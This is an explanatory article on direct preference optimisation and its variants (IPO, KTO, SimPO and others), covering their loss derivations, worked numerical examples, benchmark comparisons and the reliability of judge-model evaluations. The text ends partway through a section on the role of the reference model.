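# DPO and its variants compared: generalisation, data efficiency and robustness in the 2024 literature and since

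## How models are trained from a fixed set of preferences

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on preference pairs. Each pair consists of a prompt and two responses, one labelled better (the chosen response) and one labelled worse (the rejected response). The labels come from people or from another AI model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) showed in *Direct Preference Optimization* that a model can learn from such pairs without the separate reward model and reinforcement learning that earlier methods needed.

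DPO is a form of offline preference optimisation, which trains a model on a fixed set of compared or rated responses. Online training, the main alternative, samples new responses from the model as it changes. Since 2023 researchers have proposed dozens of variants of DPO, often reporting that theirs generalises better, needs less data or tolerates more wrong labels. Most of the evidence for these claims comes from a handful of data sets and from tests in which one language model judges another's responses.

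### From imitation to comparison

A language model assigns a probability to every possible response to a prompt. Pre-training on a large body of text makes the model good at continuing text, but not necessarily at answering requests. Developers therefore usually start with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example responses. SFT uses only good answers, so the model gets no information about what to avoid, and somebody has to write the examples. Preference data became attractive because choosing the better of two answers is often easier than writing a good one.

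Learning from comparisons requires some rule that connects them to quality. The usual rule is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It supposes that every response y to a prompt x has a hidden score, or reward, r(x, y), and that the chance of a person preferring one response to another depends only on the difference between their scores:

$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

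Under the Bradley-Terry model, two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A score difference of 1 gives the higher-scoring response a 73% chance, and a difference of 3 gives it 95%. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026), a survey of the field, lists two common ways that real preferences violate this model. People's preferences can be circular (A over B, B over C, C over A) when different qualities decide different comparisons. Annotators also disagree, so a single score averages over people who want different things. DPO uses the Bradley-Terry model, so it has both problems.

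The older way to train a model from preferences has three stages, starting with SFT. Developers next train a reward model, a second network that scores responses, to make the recorded preferences as probable as possible under the Bradley-Terry formula. They then train the language model by reinforcement learning, usually with proximal policy optimisation (PPO). The language model generates responses, the reward model scores them, and PPO makes the responses that scored well more likely.

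A reward model is only reliable on responses similar to those it learned from, and training a language model to score highly may lead it to produce responses whose scores are unreliable. The training objective therefore includes a penalty on the KL divergence, which measures how far the model's distribution over responses has moved from that of a frozen reference model, normally a copy of the SFT model. The penalty also helps to keep the responses varied.

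This process is cumbersome. *A Comprehensive Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes PPO as needing four models in memory: the model being trained, the reference model, the reward model and a "critic" that estimates expected reward. The model being trained must also generate text throughout training, and the results depend heavily on the settings.

### Deriving the DPO loss

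DPO starts from the same objective as PPO. Write π for the model in training and π_ref for the reference model. For a given prompt, the aim is to find the π that achieves

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

where β sets the price of moving away from the reference. The KL divergence is itself an average over responses drawn from π, the average of log(π/π_ref), so the two terms combine into one. Dividing by −β turns the maximum into a minimum:

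$$\min_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} - \frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right]$$

Now define a new distribution, which multiplies each reference probability by exp(r/β) and then rescales:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right), \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

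Z(x) is the normaliser, the number that makes the probabilities sum to one. The quantity to minimise then becomes KL(π‖π\*) − log Z(x). Since log Z(x) does not depend on π, π affects only the KL term. That term is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best possible model is π\*.

This closed-form solution was known before DPO, and on its own it is of little practical use, because Z(x) is a sum over every response the model could conceivably write. Rafailov and colleagues turned the equation round. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

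$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$$

The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between the rewards of two responses to the same prompt. The term β log Z(x) is the same for both, so it cancels. What remains contains only probabilities that a language model can compute. Putting the model in training, π_θ, in place of the unknown π\*, and choosing its parameters to make the recorded labels as probable as possible, gives the DPO loss for a chosen response y_w and a rejected response y_l:

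$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\rho(y_w) - \rho(y_l)]\big), \qquad \rho(y) = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

Here ρ(y) is the log-ratio of a response, which is positive if the response has become more probable than under the reference model and negative if it has become less probable. Training minimises the average loss over all pairs. It requires two models, compared with four for PPO, and does not involve generating text.

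The quantity β log(π_θ/π_ref) is called the implicit reward because it replaces the reward model's score. Two reward functions that differ only by an amount fixed for each prompt predict the same preferences and lead to the same best model. Rafailov and colleagues proved that every family of such equivalent functions contains exactly one implicit reward, provided the reference model gives every response some probability. Writing rewards in this form therefore doesn't limit which preferences or best models they can represent.

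DPO is equivalent to RLHF at the optimum, but a real training run may be far from it. PPO applies its KL penalty throughout training, while Raheja and Pochhi note that DPO's constraint holds only at the optimal solution. The DPO loss also uses only two responses per prompt and does not constrain the probabilities of the others.

### A worked example

Suppose that partway through training the log-ratio, log(π_θ/π_ref), is +1 for the chosen response and −3 for the rejected one. The chosen response is then about 2.7 times as probable as it was under the reference model, and the rejected response about one twentieth as probable. With β = 0.1, the default in the DPO paper, the implicit rewards are 0.1 and −0.3, so the margin is 0.4. Since σ(0.4) is about 0.60, the loss is −log 0.60, or about 0.51. At the start of training the model was identical to the reference, so both log-ratios were zero and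 the loss was −log 0.5, or about 0.69.

If training goes on widening the gap for this pair, the figures develop as follows.

| Gap between log-ratios | Margin (β = 0.1) | Probability of the recorded label | Loss | Weight on the next update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.693 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 0.60 | 0.513 | 0.40 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.73 | 0.313 | 0.27 |
| 20 | 2 | 0.88 | 0.127 | 0.12 |
| 40 | 4 | 0.98 | 0.018 | 0.018 |
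| 80 | 8 | 0.9997 | 0.0003 | 0.0003 |

The loss keeps falling as the margin grows but never reaches zero, so there is no margin at which the pair counts as learned. A gap of 40 already means that the odds of the chosen response against the rejected one have grown by a factor of about 10¹⁷, yet widening the gap still lowers the loss. The weight in the last column slows this process. Each update raises the log-probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one in proportion to σ(−margin), so pairs that the model still ranks wrongly have the most influence. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model can degenerate without this weighting.

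The loss depends only on the gap between the two log-ratios. Log-ratios of −1 for the chosen response and −5 for the rejected one give the same margin of 0.4 and the same loss of 0.51 as the pair above, even though the chosen response has become less probable than it was before training.

### The first tests of DPO

Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on three tasks, with models of up to 6 billion parameters. In the most controlled task, the model had to continue film reviews in a positive tone. A sentiment classifier served as the true reward, so they could measure both the reward and the KL divergence exactly. Over 22 training runs with different settings, DPO reached a higher reward than PPO at every level of KL divergence, even when PPO had access to the true reward.

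The second task was summarising Reddit posts. GPT-4, acting as judge, preferred DPO's summaries to human-written ones about 61% of the time, against 57% for PPO, and DPO had received almost no tuning of β. The comparison with PPO is weaker on the third task, dialogue, because the team could not get a publicly available PPO model to beat its own base model. As a stand-in for PPO, they sampled 128 responses and kept the one that a reward model scored highest. DPO did about as well as that or better. These results were promising, but they came from the method's inventors and left most questions about generalisation open, as the paper acknowledged.

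### What "generalisation", "data efficiency" and "robustness" can mean

Papers on DPO and its variants use each of these words for several different things, and evidence for one meaning says little about another.

Generalisation to *new prompts* means doing well on held-out prompts from the same source as the training data, such as other Reddit posts. Generalisation to *new domains* means doing well on a different kind of prompt. The DPO paper includes a small test of this, in which models trained on Reddit posts summarised news articles. GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to the reference summaries 36% of the time, and PPO's 26% of the time. DPO still did better than PPO, but both did far worse than on Reddit posts. Generalisation to *new responses* is less obvious and perhaps more important. The training data label a fixed set of responses, most of which the trained model would never write.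 A model may rank every training pair correctly and still write poor responses, or its implicit reward may rank unfamiliar responses badly. A single benchmark score combines all three kinds of generalisation.

Data efficiency can also mean several things: the number of preference pairs a method needs to reach a given score, the amount of SFT data it needs beforehand, or the cost of annotation. A method that can skip the SFT stage needs fewer written examples, even if it uses just as many pairs. A method could also use more labels than DPO and still cost less, because a thumbs-up on a single response is cheaper to collect than a considered comparison of two, and a label from an AI model is cheaper than one from a person.

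Robustness most naturally means tolerance of *wrong labels*, measured by the label noise rate, which is the share of pairs whose chosen and rejected labels are swapped. Researchers also call a method robust when it works across a range of *hyperparameter settings*, chiefly β and the learning rate. A loss that tolerates swapped labels may still fail badly at the wrong learning rate. Rafailov and colleagues used the word in a third sense, for the finding that DPO's summaries lost less quality than PPO's when the sampling temperature (the amount of randomness in generating text) went up.

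### The recurring data sets and tests

Reddit TL;DR and Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless data (Anthropic HH) appear often in this research. Reddit TL;DR consists of forum posts with summaries, and people compared about 93,000 pairs of these summaries. Anthropic HH contains about 170,000 dialogues between a person and an AI assistant, each ending in two alternative replies and a human label marking the preferred one.

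In *UltraFeedback*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 in place of human annotators, arguing that limits on money, time and annotators' knowledge keep human preference data small or narrow. They gathered 63,967 prompts and drew four responses to each from a pool of 17 models, ranging from the small Alpaca-7B to GPT-4. GPT-4 then scored every response from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, seeing all four responses together to keep its scoring consistent. The scores yield about 340,000 pairs. A model trained on these pairs learns GPT-4's preferences from responses that other models wrote. The prompts also include all the questions in TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, so TruthfulQA scores for models trained on UltraFeedback need to be checked for overlap.

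The tests are of two sorts. GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, has short answers that a program can check. The other three rely on a judge model:

- **MT-Bench**, from Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, has 80 questions, each with a follow-up. GPT-4 grades every answer out of 10 and the score is the average.
- **AlpacaEval 2** has 805 instructions. GPT-4 Turbo compares the model's response with one from a baseline, which is GPT-4 Turbo as well. The result is a win rate, the share of prompts on which the judge prefers the model's response.
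- **Arena-Hard**, from Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, has 500 difficult and mostly technical prompts taken from real users. The judge compares each response with a baseline model's on a five-point scale, once in each order.

### What a judge model's win rate can show

Judge models are good at telling apart models of clearly different quality, but less reliable when the models are similar. Zheng and colleagues found that, on MT-Bench questions and excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with human experts 85% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 81% of the time. GPT-4's agreement with the experts was close to 100% for very unequal models but about 70% for similar ones, where chance would give 50%. This is a weak basis for comparing two variants of DPO trained from the same starting model on the same data, since they are usually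 similar. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges, including several released in early 2026, and found that 85% raw agreement on MT-Bench falls to about 0.48 after correcting for chance, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

The tests also differ in how well they separate models. Li and colleagues found that Arena-Hard separated 87.4% of model pairs with non-overlapping confidence intervals, compared with 83.2% for length-corrected AlpacaEval 2 and only 22.6% for MT-Bench. A difference of a tenth of a point on MT-Bench is therefore weak evidence that one model is better than another. These percentages come from 20 well-known models of very different strength, which are easier to separate than closely matched ones. When *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) compared ten current frontier models, real differences between them accounted for only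 1.9–4.2% of the variation in scores on three of four sets of prompts.

Length was the best-known distortion in the 2024 results. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) asked the same GPT-4 model to be concise or detailed, and its win rate ranged from 22.9% to 64.3%. To correct for this, they used a regression that predicts the judge's verdict from the model's identity, the difference in length and the difficulty of the instruction. Setting the length difference to zero estimates the win rate the model would have had if its responses were as long as the baseline's. In the same experiment, this length-controlled win rate ranged from 41.9% to 51.6%, and the correction raised the correlation with Chatbot Arena, a large public ranking by human votes, from 0.94 to 0.98. However, the regression needs both short and long responses from each model to estimate the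 effect of length, and *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out that AlpacaEval does not check whether it has them.

Norman and colleagues found almost no relation between a response's length and the verdict for any of their 21 judges, so length bias may be fading. Those judges did not include GPT-4 Turbo, which was used in many of the 2024 experiments.

The judge's instructions can affect the result as much as its biases. In the DPO paper's own check, people preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's in 58% of comparisons. With GPT-4 as the judge, the figure was 47% when the prompt was simply to pick the better summary and 54% when it also mentioned concision, so the wording changed which method won.

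*Preference Leakage* (2025) reports that judges favour models trained on data from a model related to the judge, including one in the same model family. This applies to training on UltraFeedback and testing on AlpacaEval 2, because GPT-4 labelled the pairs and GPT-4 Turbo judges the outputs. The bias probably inflates the gain over the SFT model more than it changes the ranking of variants trained on the same pairs, though a method that fits GPT-4's preferences more closely could still benefit.

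An AI judge's verdicts are not fully repeatable either. Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, ran the same GPT-4.1 judge three times on the same answers to the newer Arena-Hard v2.0 prompts, with the randomness setting at zero. The total score moved by about one point, but the outcome changed on 21.2% of prompts, and the model under test ranked 11th, 7th and 11th out of 28. A lead of about one point between two variants could therefore come from rerunning the judge alone, and retraining the models would add further variation. This also matters for training data, because a preference label from an AI judge is the same kind of verdict.

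Finally, a high win rate does not show that the answers are correct. In a small test by Zheng and colleagues, GPT-4 accepted wrong answers to mathematics questions in 14 of 20 cases, including questions it could solve when asked separately. Supplying a reference solution cut the failures to 3. GSM8K avoids this problem because it needs no judge, but it measures only one narrow skill.

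## Variants that keep the reference model: IPO and KTO

The DPO loss keeps falling as the gap between the chosen and rejected responses grows, and DPO needs paired data. Two well-known variants each change one of these features but still measure responses against the reference model. Identity preference optimisation (IPO) gives the gap a finite target. Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO) learns from single responses labelled good or bad.

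### Why β does not always restrain DPO

In DPO, β is supposed to govern how far the model moves from the reference, but whether it does so depends on the labels. Suppose several people compare the same two responses and a share p of them prefer the first. The DPO loss, averaged over their labels, is lowest when the model's implied preference probability equals p. This happens when the gap between the log-ratios is

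$$\rho(y_1)-\rho(y_2) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

With p = 0.8, the best gap is about 13.9 at β = 0.1 and 1.4 at β = 1, so raising β keeps the model closer to the reference model. With p = 1, the logarithm is infinite, so the best gap is infinite at every value of β.

Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) identified this weakness in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* and argued that small samples make it common. Even if only 80% of people would prefer the first response, there is a 51% chance that three annotators all choose it. Labels are always unanimous when each pair has only one, as in Anthropic HH. When the labels are unanimous, DPO treats even a mild preference as certain.

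*Explicit Preference Optimization* (Hu, Kong and colleagues, 2025) shows that if each prompt has two responses and one label, the model that minimises the DPO loss doesn't depend on the reference model, whatever the value of β. In practice, DPO models still resemble their reference, which Hu and colleagues attribute to constraints on training that aren't part of the loss, such as early stopping.

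The older method, which trains a separate reward model, is less exposed to this problem. A reward model would also need infinite scores to fit unanimous labels perfectly, but in practice developers regularise it, so its scores stay finite and the KL penalty still has an effect when PPO trains the language model. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argued that DPO loses this protection because it has no separate reward model.

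### How IPO sets a finite target

IPO comes from a more general objective, in which the model maximises some increasing function Ψ of the probability that its response beats another, minus the usual KL penalty. If the Bradley-Terry model holds, choosing Ψ(q) = log(q/(1−q)) gives the same best model as DPO. This function has no upper limit and is steep near 1, so raising a response's chance of winning from 99% to 99.9% adds as much to the objective as raising it from 50% to 91%.

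IPO uses the win probability itself, Ψ(q) = q. Because this can never exceed 1, the KL penalty remains effective even when the labels are unanimous. IPO also doesn't rely on the Bradley-Terry model.

The step from this objective to a loss resembles the derivation of DPO. For the best possible model, the gap between two log-ratios equals the difference between the responses' average win probabilities, divided by β. Those probabilities are unknown, but Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues proved that fitting the gap to the recorded labels leads to the same solution on average. Each pair enters the calculation twice, once in each order. In one order the target for the gap is 1/β, and in the other it is 0. The two squared errors together are smallest halfway between these targets, which gives the IPO loss:

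$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{IPO}} = \left(\rho(y_w)-\rho(y_l)-\frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2$$

In the earlier DPO example, the log-ratios were +1 and −3, so the gap was 4. With β = 0.1, the IPO target is 5, at which the odds of the chosen response against the rejected one have grown by a factor of about 150. The loss at a gap of 4 is 1, and the next update widens the gap. At 5 the loss is zero and the pair has no further effect, whereas under DPO the gap would go on growing. If updates from other pairs push the gap past 5, the loss rises and this pair's updates narrow the gap. A gap of 10 has a loss of 25, the same as at the start of training.

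The finite target is relative to the reference model, and *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) shows that a model can reach zero loss on a pair and still assign the rejected response a higher probability than the chosen one. If the reference model made the rejected response 3,000 times as probable as the chosen one, a gap of 5 leaves it about 20 times as probable.

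Like DPO, IPO controls only the gap between the two responses' log-ratios, not how far each one moves, as *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) points out. For example, log-ratios of −10 and −15 meet a target gap of 5 just as well as +1 and −4.

Finally, the target is the same for every pair, including those on prompts that the reference model already handled optimally. Hu and colleagues proved that this leads to a trade-off for a broad family of losses that includes DPO and IPO. Under mild assumptions, if minimising such a loss improves the model where the reference was poor, it must also make the model worse where the reference was optimal. The theorem applies to exact minimisers, which real training runs seldom reach.

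### The original tests of IPO

The IPO paper's experiments did not use a language model. The simplest case had two possible responses, one always preferred, and a reference model that gave each a probability of 50%. The best model under DPO gives the preferred response a probability of 100% at every β. Under IPO the probability is σ(1/(2β)), which is 99.3% at β = 0.1, 62% at β = 1 and 51% at β = 10.

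The next experiments had three possible responses and used three adjustable numbers instead of a neural network. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues trained on three recorded comparisons for 18,000 steps and repeated each run ten times. DPO put all the probability on the top-ranked response at every value of β they tried, whereas IPO stayed near the reference when β was large. When a response never won a comparison, DPO pushed its probability to zero. This matters for language models because most possible responses never appear in the data and many others appear only once. The largest experiment had four possible responses.

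These tests confirm the algebra, but they could not show how much overfitting matters in a network with billions of parameters that developers train for only one or two epochs (passes through the data). Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues left language models to future work, and other researchers later found in experiments that IPO was more resistant to over-training.

### KTO: one response, one label

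Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) developed KTO because, they argued, preference pairs are scarce and expensive, while approval or disapproval of a single response is abundant and cheap. They also had some evidence that such labels might be enough. An offline version of PPO that gave every chosen response a reward of +1 and every rejected response −1 did as well as DPO on six of seven models and fell behind only on the largest, which had 30 billion parameters.

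KTO's loss function is modelled on prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people judge uncertain outcomes. In this theory, people see outcomes as gains or losses relative to a reference point. Each further unit of gain or loss matters less than the one before, and losses count for more than gains of the same size. With the median values from Tversky and Kahneman's experiments, a $100 gain has a subjective value of about 58, and a $100 loss has one of about −129.

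KTO replaces their curve with the logistic function σ, which is numerically more stable and also flattens in both directions. The loss for a single response y is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{KTO}}=\begin{cases}\lambda_D\,\big[1-\sigma\big(\beta(\rho(y)-z_0)\big)\big] & \text{if } y \text{ is good}\\[4pt] \lambda_U\,\big[1-\sigma\big(\beta(z_0-\rho(y))\big)\big] & \text{if } y \text{ is bad}\end{cases}$$

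The reference point z₀ is the KL divergence between the model in training and the reference model, which is the average log-ratio of the trained model's own responses. A good response therefore counts as a gain only if training has raised its probability more than it has raised the probability of the model's typical response. The idea is that crudely raising the probability of good examples also raises z₀, so the model makes progress only by learning what makes those examples good.

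Measuring z₀ exactly would require sampling from the model throughout training, so KTO estimates it roughly. In each small batch, it pairs each prompt with the response to a different prompt, averages the log-ratios of these mismatched pairs and replaces a negative average with zero. Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge that this estimate is biased. They avoid the matched responses, which are unrepresentative because annotators picked them out as especially good or bad.

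KTO weights desirable examples by λ_D and undesirable ones by λ_U, mainly to balance the data. If there are ten bad examples for every good one, Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend setting λ_D between 10 and 15 and λ_U at 1. The two weights replace loss aversion in prospect theory, but correspond to it only loosely. Both equal 1 by default, so standard KTO is not loss-averse, and the recommended range gives good examples 1 to 1.5 times the total weight of bad ones. Ethayarajh and colleagues also accept that people almost certainly judge text differently from the monetary gambles to which prospect theory's curve was fitted.

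### How training behaves under KTO

Suppose z₀ is 2 and β is 0.1 for the pair with log-ratios of +1 and −3. With weights of 1, the good response has a loss of 0.525 and the bad one 0.378. If both log-ratios fall by 2, the first loss rises to 0.574 and the second falls to 0.332. KTO gives each response its own loss, but the total hardly changes (from 0.903 to 0.906), so KTO does little to stop both responses from becoming less probable together. Ethayarajh and colleagues report that this happens when the learning rate is too high.

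KTO differs more sharply from DPO on examples that the model gets badly wrong. DPO gives these the most weight, whereas KTO gives the most weight to examples whose log-ratio is near z₀ and less to those further away in either direction. With β = 0.1, a good response whose log-ratio is 60 below z₀ has only about 1% of the maximum influence. This low weight helps if the response is mislabelled, but hurts if the label is right and the example is merely difficult. Ethayarajh and colleagues recognise the risk of underfitting and suggest a lower β and more epochs.

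They also compared the two losses on contradictory labels. If 60% of annotators prefer response A to response B and β is 0.1, the optimal model under DPO still gives B the higher probability whenever the reference model made B more than about 58 times as probable as A. KTO with equal weights always pushes the model towards A, but the push only weakens and has no finite target, which is close to the behaviour IPO was designed to prevent.

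Hu and colleagues later criticised KTO because its training does not explicitly optimise its stated loss. The true gradient of the loss includes the effect of each update on z₀, because z₀ depends on the model's parameters, but KTO treats z₀ as a constant when it computes an update. No update therefore directly lowers the KL divergence, and z₀ only changes how strongly each example counts. Hu and colleagues say that this could in principle harm convergence, though they don't show that it does. Ethayarajh and colleagues state the choice openly and say that it makes training more stable. z₀ was still useful in their tests, where fixing it at zero lowered the GSM8K score by 4.0 points.

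### The original tests of KTO

Ethayarajh and colleagues first compared KTO and DPO on seven Pythia and Llama models with 1.4 to 30 billion parameters. They split each preference pair into one good and one bad example for KTO. They then used GPT-4 to compare each model's responses with the ones that would have served as SFT targets. After SFT, KTO was competitive with DPO at every size. Without SFT, KTO did better than DPO on all three Llama models, significantly so at 7 and 30 billion parameters, but there was no significant difference on the Pythia models.

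The results for small models are weak evidence of how the two methods compare. In the same set-up, preference training gave almost no improvement over SFT alone in models of up to 7 billion parameters, and two methods that have little effect will appear equal.

In a second set of tests, the SFT version of Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter chat model, was trained for one epoch on UltraFeedback. One of the two KTO conditions used only one response from each pair, which halved the data.

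| Test | SFT only | DPO | KTO | KTO, one response per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 57.2 | 58.2 | 58.6 | 58.0 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 39.0 | 40.0 | 53.5 | 50.0 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 30.1 | 30.1 | 30.9 | 30.7 |
| BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning) | 46.3 | 44.1 | 52.6 | 49.9 |
| TydiQA (questions in several languages) | 36.3 | 36.5 | 31.2 | 37.7 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (win rate) | 6.4 | 7.8 | 12.5 | 11.6 |

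KTO's advantage is large on GSM8K and BIG-Bench Hard but negligible on general knowledge and programming. It lost about five points on TydiQA, although the version trained on half the data did not.

KTO also did better than DPO in a small human evaluation. Annotators compared responses from KTO and DPO versions of a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model with the SFT targets on 214 prompts. They preferred the KTO model's response 72.9% of the time and the DPO model's 62.1%, a significant difference. With GPT-4 as the judge, the figures were 65.2% and 60.0%, and the difference was not significant.

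**Unpaired data.** To check whether KTO benefits from examples that came from pairs, Ethayarajh and colleagues used it to train the Mistral model on OpenAssistant, a collection of rated conversations, with only one response per prompt. This removed 72% of the data. KTO's win rate was 63.1%, compared with 65.2% on all the data and 60.0% for DPO. The lead over DPO is within the margin of error, but KTO matched DPO with much less data. However, the labels still came from comparisons. A response counted as good if it had beaten another one, and users may not give thumbs-up ratings that way.

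The best-known claim for KTO is that it can match DPO with up to 90% fewer good examples. Ethayarajh and colleagues discarded growing shares of the good responses before training Llama-7B, and raised λ_D to 13.33 to compensate. Even with one good example for every ten bad ones, KTO outperformed DPO. But they kept all the bad examples, so the total amount of data fell by only 45%. The same paper also found that preference training had little benefit at this model size, so DPO was an easy baseline to beat.

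On the Llama models with 13 and 30 billion parameters, KTO applied directly to the pre-trained model was competitive with SFT followed by KTO. This was not true of any other method tested. Without SFT, DPO produced much longer responses that rambled and included whole invented conversations. In later results for Llama 3 8B, KTO had a length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 of 11.3% without SFT and 10.6% with it, but its GSM8K score was about two points lower without SFT. Skipping SFT may therefore slightly reduce performance on some tasks.

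### Other pointwise methods: APO-Zero, NCA and Cal-DPO

Several other methods act on each response's own log-ratio and not just on the gap. APO-Zero, from *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, raises the likelihood of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one, each relative to the reference model. Apart from a constant, its loss on paired data is the same as KTO's with equal weights and z₀ fixed at zero.

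*Noise Contrastive Alignment of Language Models with Explicit Rewards* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2024) introduces noise contrastive alignment (NCA), which trains the model to distinguish the ideal model's responses from the reference model's. For a pair, the chosen response's implicit reward has a target of log 2 (about 0.69), while the rejected response's implicit reward has no lower limit.

*Cal-DPO* (2024) adds a calibration term to the pairwise DPO loss, so that the loss depends on the size of each implicit reward as well as the difference between the two.

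Raising the probability of the chosen response helps only if that response is better than what the model would write itself. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* reports that about 80% of the chosen responses in UltraFeedback came from models weaker than Llama-3-8B-Instruct. For cases where the chosen response is worse than the model's own, it proposes a second loss, APO-down, which lowers the probability of both responses but lowers the rejected one's more.

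### Who tuned the baselines

Nearly all of these results come from researchers presenting a new method. They know which settings suit their own method, and they often run DPO with settings from someone else's paper. Ethayarajh and colleagues took most of DPO's settings from its original code and generally used the same learning rate for KTO. This didn't necessarily favour KTO, because they later found that it works best at two to ten times DPO's learning rate. However, when they varied KTO's β and λ_D, its GSM8K score ranged from 43 to 54, a spread nearly as large as its 13.5-point lead over DPO, which they reported at a single setting.

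A method's ranking often changes when other researchers use it as a baseline. Chen and colleagues reported MT-Bench scores of 7.12 for KTO, 7.34 for DPO and 7.45 for IPO, compared with 7.52 and 7.63 for their own two methods. In their results on the older version of AlpacaEval, KTO scored higher than DPO. Such small differences on MT-Bench are weak evidence. Chen and colleagues' methods also learned from ratings of all the responses to each prompt, while the others used preference pairs.

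In Hu and colleagues' test on AlpacaEval 2, IPO had a length-controlled win rate of 13.3%, DPO 16.7% and their own method 20.3%. In a separate test on Anthropic HH, they set β to 0.1 for both DPO and IPO, although β means something different in each. They also trained KTO at a fifth of the learning rate its inventors suggest as a starting point.

The clearest conflict concerns APO-Zero, which is essentially KTO without z₀. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* reports that APO losses beat both DPO and KTO on all four of its data sets, while Ethayarajh and colleagues found that removing z₀ made KTO worse. Both results may be correct, because the two papers used different models and tests. But choosing the better of two APO variants for each data set is also a form of tuning.

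A comparison by a method's inventors can therefore show that the method works in at least one set-up, and roughly how well, but not that DPO would still lose after an equally thorough search over β and the learning rate. Inventors' tests of changes to their own method are usually more reliable, since the same people ran every version under similar conditions. For example, replacing KTO's curve with one shaped like DPO's lowered its GSM8K score by 11 points. This evidence that the curve matters is stronger than the evidence, from KTO's lead over DPO, that KTO is the better method.

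## Variants that drop the reference model: CPO, ORPO and SimPO

IPO and KTO still measure every response against the reference model. Contrastive preference optimisation (CPO), odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO) and simple preference optimisation (SimPO) drop it and score responses by the trained model's own probabilities. Training then takes less memory and compute, and the training score is closer to the probabilities the model uses to generate text. However, the loss no longer includes the part that keeps the model close to its starting point, so something else has to prevent drift.

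### What the reference model costs

Xu, Sharaf and colleagues (2024) argued in *Contrastive Preference Optimization* that DPO needs twice the memory and processing time of SFT because it stores and runs two models. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), dropping the reference model saves 70 to 140 gigabytes of memory for a model with 70 billion parameters.

In *SimPO*, Meng, Xia and Chen (2024) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on eight H100 processors. SimPO took about 20% less time than a standard implementation of DPO and used about 10% less memory per processor. The memory saving is small because the reference model only computes probabilities, whereas the model being trained also needs gradients and optimiser state, which take up much more memory. Developers can also avoid the extra memory in DPO by running the reference model over the data beforehand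 and storing its probabilities, since the reference never changes. Meng and colleagues acknowledge that this would make DPO as memory-efficient as SimPO, though it was not standard practice.

### Training on one score and writing with another

DPO's training objective also differs from how the model is used. Training raises the probability of the chosen response relative to a reference model, but the trained model generates responses without one. Meng and colleagues found that in almost half of the UltraFeedback training pairs that a DPO model's implicit reward ranked correctly, the rejected response still had the higher average log-probability per token.

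Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-Based Preference Optimization*, traced the problem to pairs on which the reference model favours the rejected response. Suppose the chosen response's log-probability is 3 below the rejected one's under the reference and 1 below it under the model in training, with β = 1. The model still favours the rejected response, but because it has narrowed the reference's gap by 2, DPO gives the pair a weight of only 0.12, while a loss without a reference would give it 0.73. At β = 0.1, gaps ten times as large produce the same weights, and gaps of that size are quite possible for responses of several hundred tokens. The reference favoured the rejected response in about 45% of UltraFeedback pairs, even when it was a Llama 3 model already trained with SimPO.

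However, a model that ranks responses correctly may not write better ones. A language model generates text one token at a time and never compares whole responses by average log-probability, so SimPO's score only approximately matches how the model generates text.

### What the reference model is for

The reference model also gives each preference pair its own baseline, because the DPO loss requires the chosen response's lead in log-probability to grow beyond its lead under the reference. Liao, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsic Mutual Information as a Modulator for Preference Optimization*, add that this comparison cancels out the popularity of stock phrases. For example, "That's a great question" is probable after almost any prompt under both models, so its log-ratio stays small.

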